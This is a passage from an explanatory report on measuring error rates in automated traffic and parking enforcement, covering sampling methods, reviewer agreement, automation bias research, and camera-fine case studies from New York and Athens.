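where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the second part comes to 1.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 8.1% to 11.9%. If the city repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 of every 100 such intervals would contain the true rate.

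To plan a sample, the city chooses the margin *d* that it can accept and solves for *n*:

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For an error rate near 10% and a margin of one percentage point, the number of cases to check is 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.01², or about 3,460. The table gives the number for other rates and margins.

| Expected error rate | Within 3 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
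|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 460 | 1,820 |
| 10% | 380 | 860 | 3,460 |
| 20% | 680 | 1,540 | 6,150 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The city does not yet know the error rate, but it can check 100 or 200 cases first and use the error rate from that sample in the formula.

The number of cases a city must check depends little on how many fines it issues, unless it issues very few. To estimate its error rate within one percentage point, a city with five million fines a year must check 3,460 of them, one with 50,000 about 3,230, and one with 5,000 about 2,040. A small city therefore has to check a much larger share of its decisions than a big one to know its error rate equally well.

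If the sample contains no errors, the formula for the interval fails because it gives a margin of error of zero. Statisticians use the *rule of three* instead. If *n* random cases contain no errors, the true error rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 cases, this is 1%. This is because if 1% of all decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

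This bound can be too high when errors are dangerous. If a city re-examines 300 approved building plans and finds no missing fire exits, as many as one in a hundred approved plans could still be missing one. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, the city would have to check 3,000 plans and find no missing exits.

### Flagged and unflagged cases

Estimating the rates of wrong flags and missed cases requires separate samples. In a hypothetical city, scan cars make 1,000,000 scans and flag 10,000 of them. Staff randomly select 1,000 flagged scans and 3,000 unflagged scans and check each one by hand.

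| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Cases in the sample | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Errors found | 80 wrong flags | 3 missed cases |
| Share of the sample | 8% | 0.1% |
| Estimated errors in the whole group | 800 | 990 |
| 95% interval | 630 to 970 | about 200 to 2,900 |

The false discovery rate is 8%, plus or minus 1.7 points. The city estimates the number of missed cases by multiplying 0.1% by 990,000, which gives 990. The usual interval does not work with only three errors, because its lower end would be below zero. By an exact calculation, three errors in 3,000 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.29%, or roughly 200 to 2,900 missed cases.

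Any judgement of the system depends heavily on the number of missed cases. With 9,200 correct flags and 990 missed cases, the scan cars catch 90% of offences. With 200 missed cases they catch 98%, and with 2,900 only 76%. The city knows quite well how many of its flags are wrong, but it can't tell whether the system misses one offence in 50 or one in four.

Staff also need to weight the two results before combining them. The sample contains 83 errors in 4,000 cases, or 2.1%, but this doesn't estimate the city's error rate, because staff drew one in ten of the flags and only one in 330 of the other scans. Each wrong flag in the sample therefore represents ten in the city, and each missed case represents 330. With these weights, the estimate is about 1,790 errors in a million scans, or 0.18%.

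Missed cases take much more checking to measure than wrong flags because they are rarer, and the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many errors the sample contains. To estimate either rate to within a fifth of its value, the city has to find roughly 90 to 100 errors. About 1,100 flags are enough, since 8% of flags are wrong. The city would have to check about 96,000 unflagged scans, because only one in a thousand is a missed case. At three minutes each, checking the flags takes 55 hours and checking the unflagged scans takes 4,800 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

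A city can reduce this work by sampling more heavily where it expects misses, for instance among plates that the software read with low confidence. Suppose 40,000 of the unflagged scans are low-confidence reads, and a sample of 1,500 of them contains 30 missed cases. This gives a usable estimate of 800 missed cases among the 40,000. But if staff also check 1,500 of the other 950,000 scans and find no misses, there could still be up to 1,900 missed cases in that group, by the rule of three.

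The city can also park its own cars without paying and count how often the scan car flags them. If the scan car flags 270 out of 300, the catch rate is 90%, plus or minus 3.4 points. This takes far less work than looking through 96,000 scans, but it only covers situations that staff thought to set up, so it may miss cases such as a dented plate or a car half hidden behind a van.

When a system chooses whom to inspect, the city learns outcomes only for those it inspects (the selective labels problem), so even a careful second look at the file may not reveal a missed case.

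### What auditors found among New York's rejected cases

Auditors in New York sampled speed-camera cases that never led to a fine. The city's cameras record cars going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit near schools. A contractor, Verra, first screens these events and rejects those it considers unusable, and city staff review the rest before sending fines. In 2022, Verra rejected 36.6% of all events. The city never checked whether these rejections were correct, and the contract did not give the city access to the images, according to the New York City Comptroller's *New York City Department of Transportation's Speed Camera Program* (2024).

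The auditors randomly selected 195 of the 424,528 events that Verra had rejected between 15 November and 31 December 2022, and watched the recordings. They found that Verra had wrongly rejected 12 of the 195, or 6.1%. For example, it had mistaken a postal vehicle for an ambulance or fire engine, and had rejected five garbage trucks under a rule for bus lanes. In another 11 cases, Verra had no records to support its reason for the rejection.

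If the 195 cases are treated as a simple random sample, the 12 errors give an interval of roughly 3% to 10% for the error rate, or 13,000 to 45,000 lost fines in six and a half weeks. The auditors wrote that their sample results could not be projected to all events, but they still estimated the lost revenue at about $865,500. At $50 a fine, that is about 17,300 fines, or 4% of the rejections. Applying the sample's 6.1% error rate to every rejected event would have given $1.3 million, so the auditors may have weighted the different reasons for rejection separately, but they do not explain the calculation.

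The sample was too small to say much about any single reason for rejection. Of ten events that Verra had rejected because no vehicle was present, four did show a vehicle. With only ten cases, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. The finding was still a useful warning, because Verra admitted that it had been applying the no-vehicle rule incorrectly. That rule accounted for most of the rejections at two cameras where almost no events led to a fine. One of them, in Queens, recorded 702 events, which led to 13 fines.

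The auditors could choose only from those few weeks because Verra deletes rejected events after 45 days. They also measured only the mistakes in Verra's screening. Their sample could not include speeding cars that the camera failed to record, because those cars were not among the 424,528 events. The city's transport department agreed to request the footage regularly and check samples of rejected events itself.

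### Separate samples for districts and groups

The overall error rate can be acceptable even if the system works badly in one district. Suppose the 10,000 flags in the example come from two districts, 8,000 from the centre and 2,000 from the outskirts, and staff check 400 from each. They find 20 wrong flags in the centre sample (5%) and 80 in the outskirts sample (20%). The margins of error are 2.1 and 3.9 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

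The simple average of the two areas' error rates is 12.5%, but the centre has four times as many flags. Weighted by the number of flags, the city-wide rate is 8%, as before. If a city published only the 8%, drivers in the outskirts would not know that one in five flags there is wrong.

A citywide sample usually contains too few cases from a small district to estimate the district's error rate precisely. If a district produces 5% of the flags, a random sample of 1,000 flags will include about 50 from that district. If four of those were wrong, the measured error rate would be 8%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 2% to 19%. When the error rate is near 10%, the city needs to check about 380 flags from each district to estimate that district's rate to within three percentage points. For ten districts, that is 3,800 flags, more than the city needs to estimate the citywide rate to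 within one point.

The city can only draw separate samples for groups that it can identify in its records. Every scan has a location, so the city can sample by district. Disabled drivers with a paper permit are harder to sample, because the Dutch parking register does not normally show who they are. A city would have to find them another way, such as asking permit holders to volunteer, and volunteers may differ from other permit holders.

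### When the people checking disagree

The examples so far depend on the reference judgement being correct. But two experienced officers can look at the same photograph of a van and disagree about whether someone was loading it. A city can find out how often this happens by having two people independently judge every case in the sample. The table shows a possible result for the 1,000 flags.

| | Second judge: flag is right | Second judge: flag is wrong |
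|---|---|---|
| First judge: flag is right | 900 | 15 |
| First judge: flag is wrong | 25 | 60 |

The judges agree in 960 cases, or 96%. This sounds excellent, but most flags are right, so two people who mostly answered "right" without looking would also agree most of the time. The first judge called 8.5% of the flags wrong and the second 7.5%. If they had handed out these answers at random, they would still have agreed in 85.3% of cases. A common measure called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

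kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.960 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.73, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. There is no fixed value at which judgements become good enough. If kappa is low, the written definition of an error is probably unclear, and the city should clarify it before checking thousands more cases.

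A third person then settles the 40 disputed cases. If they find that 20 of those flags are wrong, the total is 80 and the false discovery rate is 8%. Without a third judge, the city would know only that between 60 and 100 flags are wrong, or 6% to 10%. This uncertainty of 2 points either way is slightly larger than the sampling error of 1.7 points, and checking more cases would not reduce it.

Some cases remain undecidable however many people review them. They need a category of their own, because the error rate can depend heavily on whether they count as errors. In New York, Verra's error rate was about 6% if only the clear mistakes counted and 12% if the undocumented rejections counted too. In Baltimore, the first audit found that about 10% of tickets were wrong and more than 36% were either wrong or questionable.

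Even perfect agreement does not prove that the judges are right. If a disabled driver's permit is not visible in the photograph, both judges will probably approve the fine, and a third would do the same. To find such errors, the people checking need information that the original reviewer did not have. For a sample of 1,000 fines, a city could write to each driver and ask whether they had a permit or were unloading. Since drivers have a reason to say yes, the city would also have to ask for a copy of the permit or a delivery note.

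## How well do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Suppose a camera system sends 10,000 flags to a city's reviewers, and 10% of the flags are wrong. The reviewers reject 60% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. The city then issues 8,950 fines, of which 400 (4.5%) are wrong. If the reviewers reject only 10% of the wrong flags, about 9.5% of the fines are wrong, which is hardly better than the 10% with no review.

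| Share of wrong flags that reviewers catch | Wrong fines issued | Right fines issued | Share of fines that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 10% | 900 | 8,550 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 400 | 8,550 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |

If *w* is the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch (the catch rate), and *r* the share of right flags that they reject by mistake, then

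false discovery rate after review = *w*(1 − *c*) / [*w*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)]

When *c* equals *r*, the reviewers might as well be rejecting flags at random, and the false discovery rate stays at 10%.

The number of rejections is a poor measure of the catch rate. In this example, reviewers who catch 10% of the wrong flags still reject 550 flags, which may look like careful work, but 450 of those flags were right. To learn the catch rate, a city has to audit a sample of both the accepted and the rejected flags. Neither New York nor Athens appears to have published a catch rate, so most of the evidence on why reviewers miss mistakes comes from experiments and from programmes that went wrong.

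### Mistakes that the picture does not show

A reviewer can reject a wrong flag only if something on the screen contradicts it. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 wrong flags depend on facts outside the picture, such as a disabled parking permit that the camera did not capture. A perfect reviewer would still approve those 300, and 3.2% of the fines would be wrong. This is the main argument for sending an officer to the car, as some Dutch cities do.

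Sometimes the evidence is in the picture but hard to see. Stavros Konstantinidis, a Greek traffic engineer quoted in topontiki.gr's *Ερωτήματα για την αξιοπιστία των «έξυπνων» καμερών* (2026), says cameras can establish speeding and red-light offences more easily than offences inside a car. A driver who touches his face may seem to be holding a phone, and a black seatbelt is hard to see against black clothes.

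Reviewers can handle unclear pictures by rejecting every flag they are unsure about, but they will also reject more correct flags. If this raised the catch rate in the example to 90% and the share of correct flags rejected to 30%, only 1.6% of fines would be wrong, but 2,700 real offenders would escape a fine instead of 450. Reviewers will each choose differently unless the city tells them whether it prefers fewer wrong fines or fewer missed offenders.

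### Trusting the machine

Reviewers can also miss obvious mistakes because they trust the system, a tendency called automation bias. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it, as when an officer approves a wrong camera flag.

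In a laboratory experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some with only the instruments. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

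A field study in London found a similar problem among police officers, who have more training and more at stake than students in a simulator. For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), Fussey and Murray observed six police trials of live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Of 42 matches, officers dismissed 16 and judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Police stopped the other 22, and only 8 of them were the person on the watchlist.

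If all 16 dismissed matches were wrong, the officers caught 16 of 30 known mistakes, a catch rate of 53%. That is close to the 60% in the opening example, but 14 of the 22 stops (64%) were still mistaken because most of the system's matches were wrong. A catch rate that would be useful for a fairly accurate system can therefore be far too low for an inaccurate one.

Other public officials have shown no special trust in algorithms. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received the same prediction from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory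 algorithm, so they may have been unusually wary of algorithms. The experiment also doesn't show that they would catch mistakes, because people may accept a wrong answer from an expert just as readily.

### Fading attention and rare mistakes

Radar operators who missed signals late in their watch prompted the classic experiment on attention. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps for two hours and report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. They missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

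This result applies most directly to a person on the loop, who watches a system for problems. An officer who approves fines has to decide on every picture, which may keep their attention up for longer. But if nearly every decision is "approve", the work becomes much like watching the pointer.

Rare mistakes are harder to catch even without fatigue, because people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

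Reviewers may catch a smaller share of mistakes as the system improves. Suppose, for illustration, that people who check fines miss 16% of mistakes when 10% of the system's flags are wrong, and 30% when only 1% are wrong. Out of 10,000 flags, they would let 160 mistakes through in the first case and 30 in the second. The city is still much better off with the better system, but the number of missed mistakes falls less than tenfold, and the city would overestimate its safety if it assumed that reviewers still caught 84% of mistakes.

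### Pace and incentives

New York's transport department says that its red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together issue more than 40,000 violations a day and that a person reviews every one, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. The department declined to say how many people do this, so outsiders can't tell how long each review takes. Reviewing 40,000 cases in a day would take about 83 people working eight hours each at one minute per case, or about 14 people at ten seconds per case.

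In New Orleans, police officers finished most of their reviews within ten seconds, which left hardly any time to look up a parking rule. This limited which mistakes they could have found, though the review times don't show what share they caught.

People also catch fewer mistakes when rejecting a suggestion takes more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. Requiring some of them to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A city creates the same incentive if its officers can approve a fine with one click but have to write a reason for rejecting it. In the same experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who favoured it.

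Accountability can reduce reviewers' errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than people who did not. But a city has to measure accuracy to hold reviewers accountable for it, and the data it already has usually measure speed instead.

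Requiring reviewers to reject a set share of flags would be a poor substitute. According to Green, a decision counts as purely automated under European and British guidance if people agree with the algorithm too often. A reviewer could pass such a test by rejecting 5% of flags at random. In the opening example, this would let 450 real offenders go and leave the share of wrong fines at 10%.

### When people do better than the machine

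Some reviewers catch many mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. It predicts how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare the scores with information from the call and from county records.

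*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than both when people outperformed the system at the task, but adding a person made the results worse when the system outperformed people.

City reviewers may do better than the software on one task and worse on another on the same day. A person can probably tell better than current traffic cameras whether a driver is holding a phone or scratching an ear. But a tired person retyping number plates could introduce more errors than they correct. A city could use its reviewers for judgements such as what a driver is doing, and leave tasks such as reading plates to the software.

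Reviewers can override an algorithm often without correcting its mistakes. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions regularly overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial. Most of the overrides he describes made decisions harsher, and judges often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same risk score. In the formula, these judges had a high *r*. Their high rate of overrides would have looked like independent judgement in an official report.

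### What the reviewers missed in New York

In 2024, cameras on New York's buses led to about 3,800 wrong tickets on two routes, the M79 in Manhattan and the Bx35 in the Bronx. More than 870 of them went to drivers who had parked legally. The MTA told NBC New York that nobody had programmed the cameras to recognise the legal parking zones that interrupt the M79 bus lane, and that the system had issued fines on both routes while they were still in a warning period.

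The second fault accounts for roughly 2,900 of the tickets, and reviewers could easily have missed it. The video may have shown a car that was blocking a bus lane. The mistake was issuing tickets during the first 60 days on a new route, when drivers should receive only warnings. To notice this, a reviewer would have needed to know when enforcement on that route began.

It is harder to explain why reviewers approved fines for legally parked cars. One of the drivers, Johnatan Cuji, pointed out that the photograph on his summons showed his car outside the bus lane. The reviewer seems to have had the evidence in his case, though other pictures may have been less clear. The transport department declined to explain the failure to NBC New York or to Rose (2025), in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*. The reviewers may have been working too fast or trusted the system's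 map over the picture, but outsiders cannot tell which.

The number of tickets one driver received should also have been a warning. George Han, who parked in a legal spot on East 79th Street, got about ten, including three that arrived on the same day. He tried to contest them, without much success. According to Rose, he received apologies only after he went public and a television station reported the story. The MTA has since cancelled the 3,800 tickets and said it would refund any payments.

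Hayden AI, which supplies the cameras, told Rose that the problem "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and was a matter of configuration. This is plausible in a narrow sense, because the cameras may have identified every car and its position correctly. But a flag also depends on the map and the calendar, and human reviewers were supposed to check the whole flag, including the parts the AI didn't produce.

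The bus cameras had issued more than 530,000 violations since 2019, so the 3,800 wrong tickets are about 0.7% of the total. The programme's actual error rate is unknown, because this figure covers only two faults that were discovered. Both affected every car in the same situation, which made them easier to notice than scattered mistakes. The share of mistakes that reviewers catch is also unknown, because the city has not said how many flags they rejected.

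The Alameda-Contra Costa Transit District, which runs buses in and around Oakland, California, also sent $110 tickets to some drivers who had parked legally, away from any bus stop, according to Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the ‘core feature’ of AI solutions* (2026). Like New York, the district said that people reviewed the tickets. The article does not give the number of wrong tickets, so the case shows only that such mistakes got past human review in a second place.

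### What the police rejected in Athens

Greek police began using AI cameras in the Athens region in January 2026 to detect speeding, red-light violations, phone use, and missing seatbelts and helmets. To Vima reported that the system recorded roughly 13,000 violations between early April and mid-May, and that one traffic police unit examined about 5,500 of them and confirmed only about 400.

| Result of the review | Cases | Share of those reviewed |
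|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | about 400 | 7% |
| Speeding cases rejected on legal grounds | about 3,800 | 69% |
| Phone, seatbelt and similar cases that the images contradicted | about 1,300 | 24% |

In the 3,800 speeding cases, the system had calculated each car's average speed between two cameras, and police officials said that Greek law provided no clear basis for fines on that evidence. The fault lay in using the method before anyone had settled whether it was legal. The cases do not show that the cameras were inaccurate, and many of the drivers may well have been speeding.

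The officers who looked at the images judged the other 1,300 cases to be real errors by the AI system. The software had mistaken vaping devices for phones and missed seatbelts against dark clothing. In one case it reported a passenger without a seatbelt in a car that had no passenger. If all 400 confirmed cases also depended on what the images showed, the false discovery rate for such flags was 1,300 out of 1,700, or 76%. The rate would be higher if some of the confirmed cases were speeding offences.

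Several news outlets combined the two groups. LiFO's *«Έξυπνες κάμερες»* repeated a claim by the television channel Mega that the cameras failed in 90% to 95% of cases. Counting all 5,100 rejected cases as failures gives 93%, but three-quarters were legal rejections. The report also described the 5,500 cases as fines drivers had received, although police had stopped most of them at the review.

These figures are less reliable than they look because they come from unnamed police officials and cover a single unit. Ekonomist's *AI kameralar emniyet kemeri takmadıkları için boş koltuklara para cezası verdi* describes them as leaked rather than official. It is also unclear how the unit chose the 5,500 cases. If it began with the doubtful ones, the remaining 7,500 could contain a larger share of real offences. The figures are good evidence that officers rejected many flags, but they do not give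 an error rate for Athens as a whole.

By June, police had issued 2,453 digital fines after human review and accepted 52 objections, or 2.1% of all fines, according to official figures in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Έξυπνες κάμερες* (2026). Of these objections, 17 involved a mismatch in the recorded time, 12 unclear features in the image, and 3 vehicles exempt from the seatbelt rule. Most of the others concerned circumstances such as a medical problem, where the offence may have happened but the driver had a good excuse.

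Dnews' *«Έξυπνες» κάμερες* reported instead that police had accepted only 2% of the objections. The broadcaster ERT, as cited by Ekonomist, put the number of objections at 420, which would mean about 12% succeeded. In the Dutch scan-car cities, 40% to 62% of objections succeeded. The Greek fines may have been more accurate because officers had already removed so many wrong flags. But drivers in Athens have to object to the police, who issued the fine, so a stricter attitude to objections could also explain the lower success rate.

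Some wrong flags did reach drivers. One man received a notice for using his phone, went to the police to see the photograph, and found that it showed him scratching his ear. Τα Νέα's *Οι έξυπνες κάμερες κυκλοφορίας δεν είναι και... τόσο έξυπνες* (2026), which reports this case, says that drivers receive a notification before police examine the images. To Vima says that officers check the images before any penalty notice goes out. Both could be right if the first notification is not yet a penalty, but then drivers have to defend themselves against flags that nobody has checked.

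The remaining mistakes can harm drivers. Tryfon Tsoumanis, a lawyer who represents drivers, told Mega that some of them have to hand in their driving licence within a few days and that filing an objection does not automatically suspend this duty, topontiki.gr reports. A driver who needs a car for work could lose income over a fine that the police later cancel.

### Why review worked better in Athens

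The Athens officers had several advantages over the reviewers in New York. Many of the mistakes were visible, since an empty seat or a vaping device shows up in the picture. Once the legal problem with the average-speed cases was known, an officer could also reject them as a group without judging any images. In New York, the map and the warning period were wrong in the system itself, and a reviewer who saw only the video and the system's label had little reason to question either.

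Mistakes were also common in Athens. An officer who finds that three out of four phone and seatbelt flags are wrong has good reason to look closely at the next one. New York's reviewers probably saw mostly correct flags, and Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed the most in that situation. This explanation fits the experiments, but neither city has published the data needed to confirm it.

The police in Athens could also let cases wait, and they had reviewed fewer than half of the 13,000 violations. Leaving cases in the queue protects drivers only as long as the police are willing to leave violations unpunished. Officials told To Vima that checking every image may become impractical when the network grows and produces thousands of violations a day. By 21 July police had confirmed about 4,000 fines, and another 388 cameras were due within ten days, according to topontiki.gr's *«Έξυπνες»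 κάμερες στους δρόμους* (2026). These may add less work than 388 AI cameras would, because Ekonomist reports that they have no AI and record only red-light violations.

Even in Athens, nobody has shown that the confirmed fines were right. Officers rejected 1,300 phone and seatbelt flags and confirmed 400. If they caught 95% of the wrong flags, they would have missed about 70, so about 17% of the confirmed cases would be wrong. The share would be that high, even with a very good catch rate, because most of the system's flags were wrong.

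### Does a rule requiring human review make things worse?

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, nearly all of them depend on people being able to find and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the great majority of studies show that people cannot do so reliably.

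Documents that call for meaningful oversight generally say reviewers should understand the system, be free to disagree with it, and consider all the relevant information. Green finds little evidence that any of these remedies works. Judges are already free to disagree and often use that freedom badly. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

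His second objection applies however good the reviewers are. A promise of human review reassures the public, so a government can introduce a system it would otherwise have to improve or abandon. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on the reviewer, who had no part in choosing or designing the system. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

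The Athens cameras are a milder example. According to Dnews, the authorities attributed the small number of successful objections to the accuracy of the digital recordings. But people can only object to flags that led to a notice, and officers had thrown out thousands of flags before that stage, so the authorities were crediting the cameras for the officers' corrections.

Green wants a public body to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. For a camera programme, this would mean running a trial to measure what share of the system's mistakes reviewers catch, before issuing the first fine. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the body could use the system. Green does not conclude that algorithms should act alone. He accepts that better design could improve human oversight, but says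 it is an open question how much.

Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight, but they start from much the same evidence. They cite Green's work, agree that oversight can fail easily, and warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. However, they treat these failures as a design problem. In their account, whether people can detect errors depends on how visible the errors are, how capable the overseers are, whether intervening has any effect, and what time, tools and clear duties the organisation provides.

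Gaube and colleagues also define oversight more broadly than Green, who uses the term for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. They include the technical team that tracks errors over weeks. In New York, such a team might have noticed that many tickets came from the same few stretches of kerb, even if every individual reviewer had missed the mistake. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the different definitions of oversight.

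Green would keep a system out of use until there is evidence that people can oversee it, whereas Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for building that oversight and list open questions about how to make it effective. Because their framework is not an experiment, it cannot show that a well-designed review would have caught New York's mistakes. Green's evidence is also limited, because much of it concerns predictions about defendants, which a judge cannot check against a picture. In Athens, officers rejected hundreds of false flags when the images contradicted them. But they had to examine about 14 flags for every fine they confirmed, which supports Green's view that a city should repair a system this inaccurate or stop using it.

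## How should limited reviewing time be spent?

Reviewing 40,000 violations, roughly what New York's cameras issue in a day, takes 333 hours at 30 seconds per case. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on cases, the city needs 48 reviewers a day.

| Time per case | Hours of reviewing a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 56 | 8 |
| 30 seconds | 333 | 48 |
| 3 minutes | 2,000 | 286 |

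A reviewer can compare a number plate with a photograph in five seconds. Watching a video and looking up a parking rule may well take three minutes, which would require 36 times as many reviewers to review the same number of cases in the same time.

The city also has to employ more people than it needs on any one day. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated staffing for breast screening in Norway and assumed 180 working days per person per year, to allow for training, breaks and sick leave. At that rate, if the cameras issue violations every day of the year, the city would need to employ about 97 reviewers to keep 48 on duty.

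Guessing the time per case is risky. Hovda and colleagues had timings for about 438,000 readings of mammograms (breast X-rays). The median was 25 seconds, but the mean was 41 seconds because some images took much longer. A city that used the median to plan for 40,000 cases would put 40 reviewers on duty, but based on the mean it would need 66. Reviewers on an understaffed team would probably spend less time on the difficult cases, which need it most.

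### Reviewing the riskiest cases first

A city that cannot spend three minutes reviewing every case can either review each one for a few seconds or review some properly and let the others through. Reviewing only some cases works if the city can tell in advance where most of the errors are.

The usual rule is to multiply the chance that a flag is wrong by the harm a wrong decision would do, and to review the flags with the highest results first. Suppose one flag has a 20% chance of being wrong and would lead to an €80 fine, so the expected harm is €16. Another flag has only a 2% chance of being wrong, but the car already has several unpaid fines, and the owner would face €1,090 in fines, clamping and towing. The expected harm is about €22, so a person should review this flag first, even though it is less likely to be wrong. If some kinds of case take far longer to review than others, the city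 should also divide the expected harm by the reviewing time.

In a larger example, a system produces 100,000 flags, of which 5,000 are wrong. Reviewers have time to check 20,000 flags and catch 70% of the wrong ones they see. Every wrong flag would do the same harm, so only the chance of error matters in choosing which to check. The 20,000 flags the system is least certain about contain 60% of the errors.

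| Flags that people review | Wrong flags among them | Wrong decisions stopped | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 at random | 1,000 | 700 | 4,300 |
| The 20,000 least certain | 3,000 | 2,100 | 2,900 |
| All 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 |

At three minutes each, 20,000 reviews take 1,000 hours. The reviewers spend 29 minutes for each wrong decision they stop if they start with the least certain flags, and 86 minutes if they choose flags at random.

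They could also spread the 1,000 hours over all the flags, which would leave 36 seconds for each. To stop 2,100 wrong decisions, they would have to catch 42% of the errors at that speed. This may be realistic if most errors are misread plates, but it is less likely if reviewers have to work out whether somebody was unloading a van.

The advantage of this approach depends on the assumption that the least certain fifth of decisions contains 60% of the errors. If it contained only 20%, reviewing it would be no better than reviewing a random fifth. A city can use its audit sample to check what share of the errors had low confidence scores.

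Breast screening in Sweden provides the best evidence from practice. In the MASAI trial, AI software rated the cancer risk of each mammogram. One radiologist read the images with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the images in the AI group went to a single reader. Across all 105,934 women, reading work was 44% lower in the AI group, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

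The trial supports giving extra attention to high-risk cases, but it doesn't show that a city can leave the others unread, because a radiologist still looked at every image. The software also advised the radiologists while they read, so the better detection may have come from this advice and not from how the trial divided the work.

### What the confidence score has to get right

Many systems attach a confidence score to each flag. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the system is right, so that about 90 of every 100 flags scored at 90% are correct. A city can rank flags by uncertainty without calibrated scores, as long as lower scores go with more errors. It does need them to multiply the chance of error by the harm an error would cause, because a wrong percentage makes the result wrong too.

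A city can test calibration by hand-checking a random sample of flags at each confidence level. The following results are hypothetical.

| Confidence score | Flags checked | Wrong flags expected | Wrong flags found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 98% | 500 | 10 | 12 |
| About 90% | 500 | 50 | 95 |
| About 70% | 500 | 150 | 155 |

The scores are about right at the top and bottom, but 19% of the flags in the middle row are wrong, almost twice the 10% that a 90% score implies. The order is still correct. But a ranking that includes harm would place the middle group too low, and the city can fix this by using 81% instead of 90% for those flags.

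The score must also refer to the whole decision, and a plate reader's score covers only the characters on the plate.

For the same reason, a wrong map or rule produces errors with high confidence scores. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 wrong flags come from a map that leaves out a legal parking zone, much as in the New York case. The camera records each car clearly and locates it precisely, so the scores are high and all 1,000 flags end up among the 80,000 that nobody reviews. The calibration test could easily miss them too, because they add only 1.25 percentage points to that group's error rate.

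The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot judge their own limits, and that even a system that detects its own uncertainty may have no way to pass the case to a person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, where a person finds that its output is wrong. Using confidence scores to choose cases for review is a form of handover, so a city needs another way to detect errors the system makes with high confidence.

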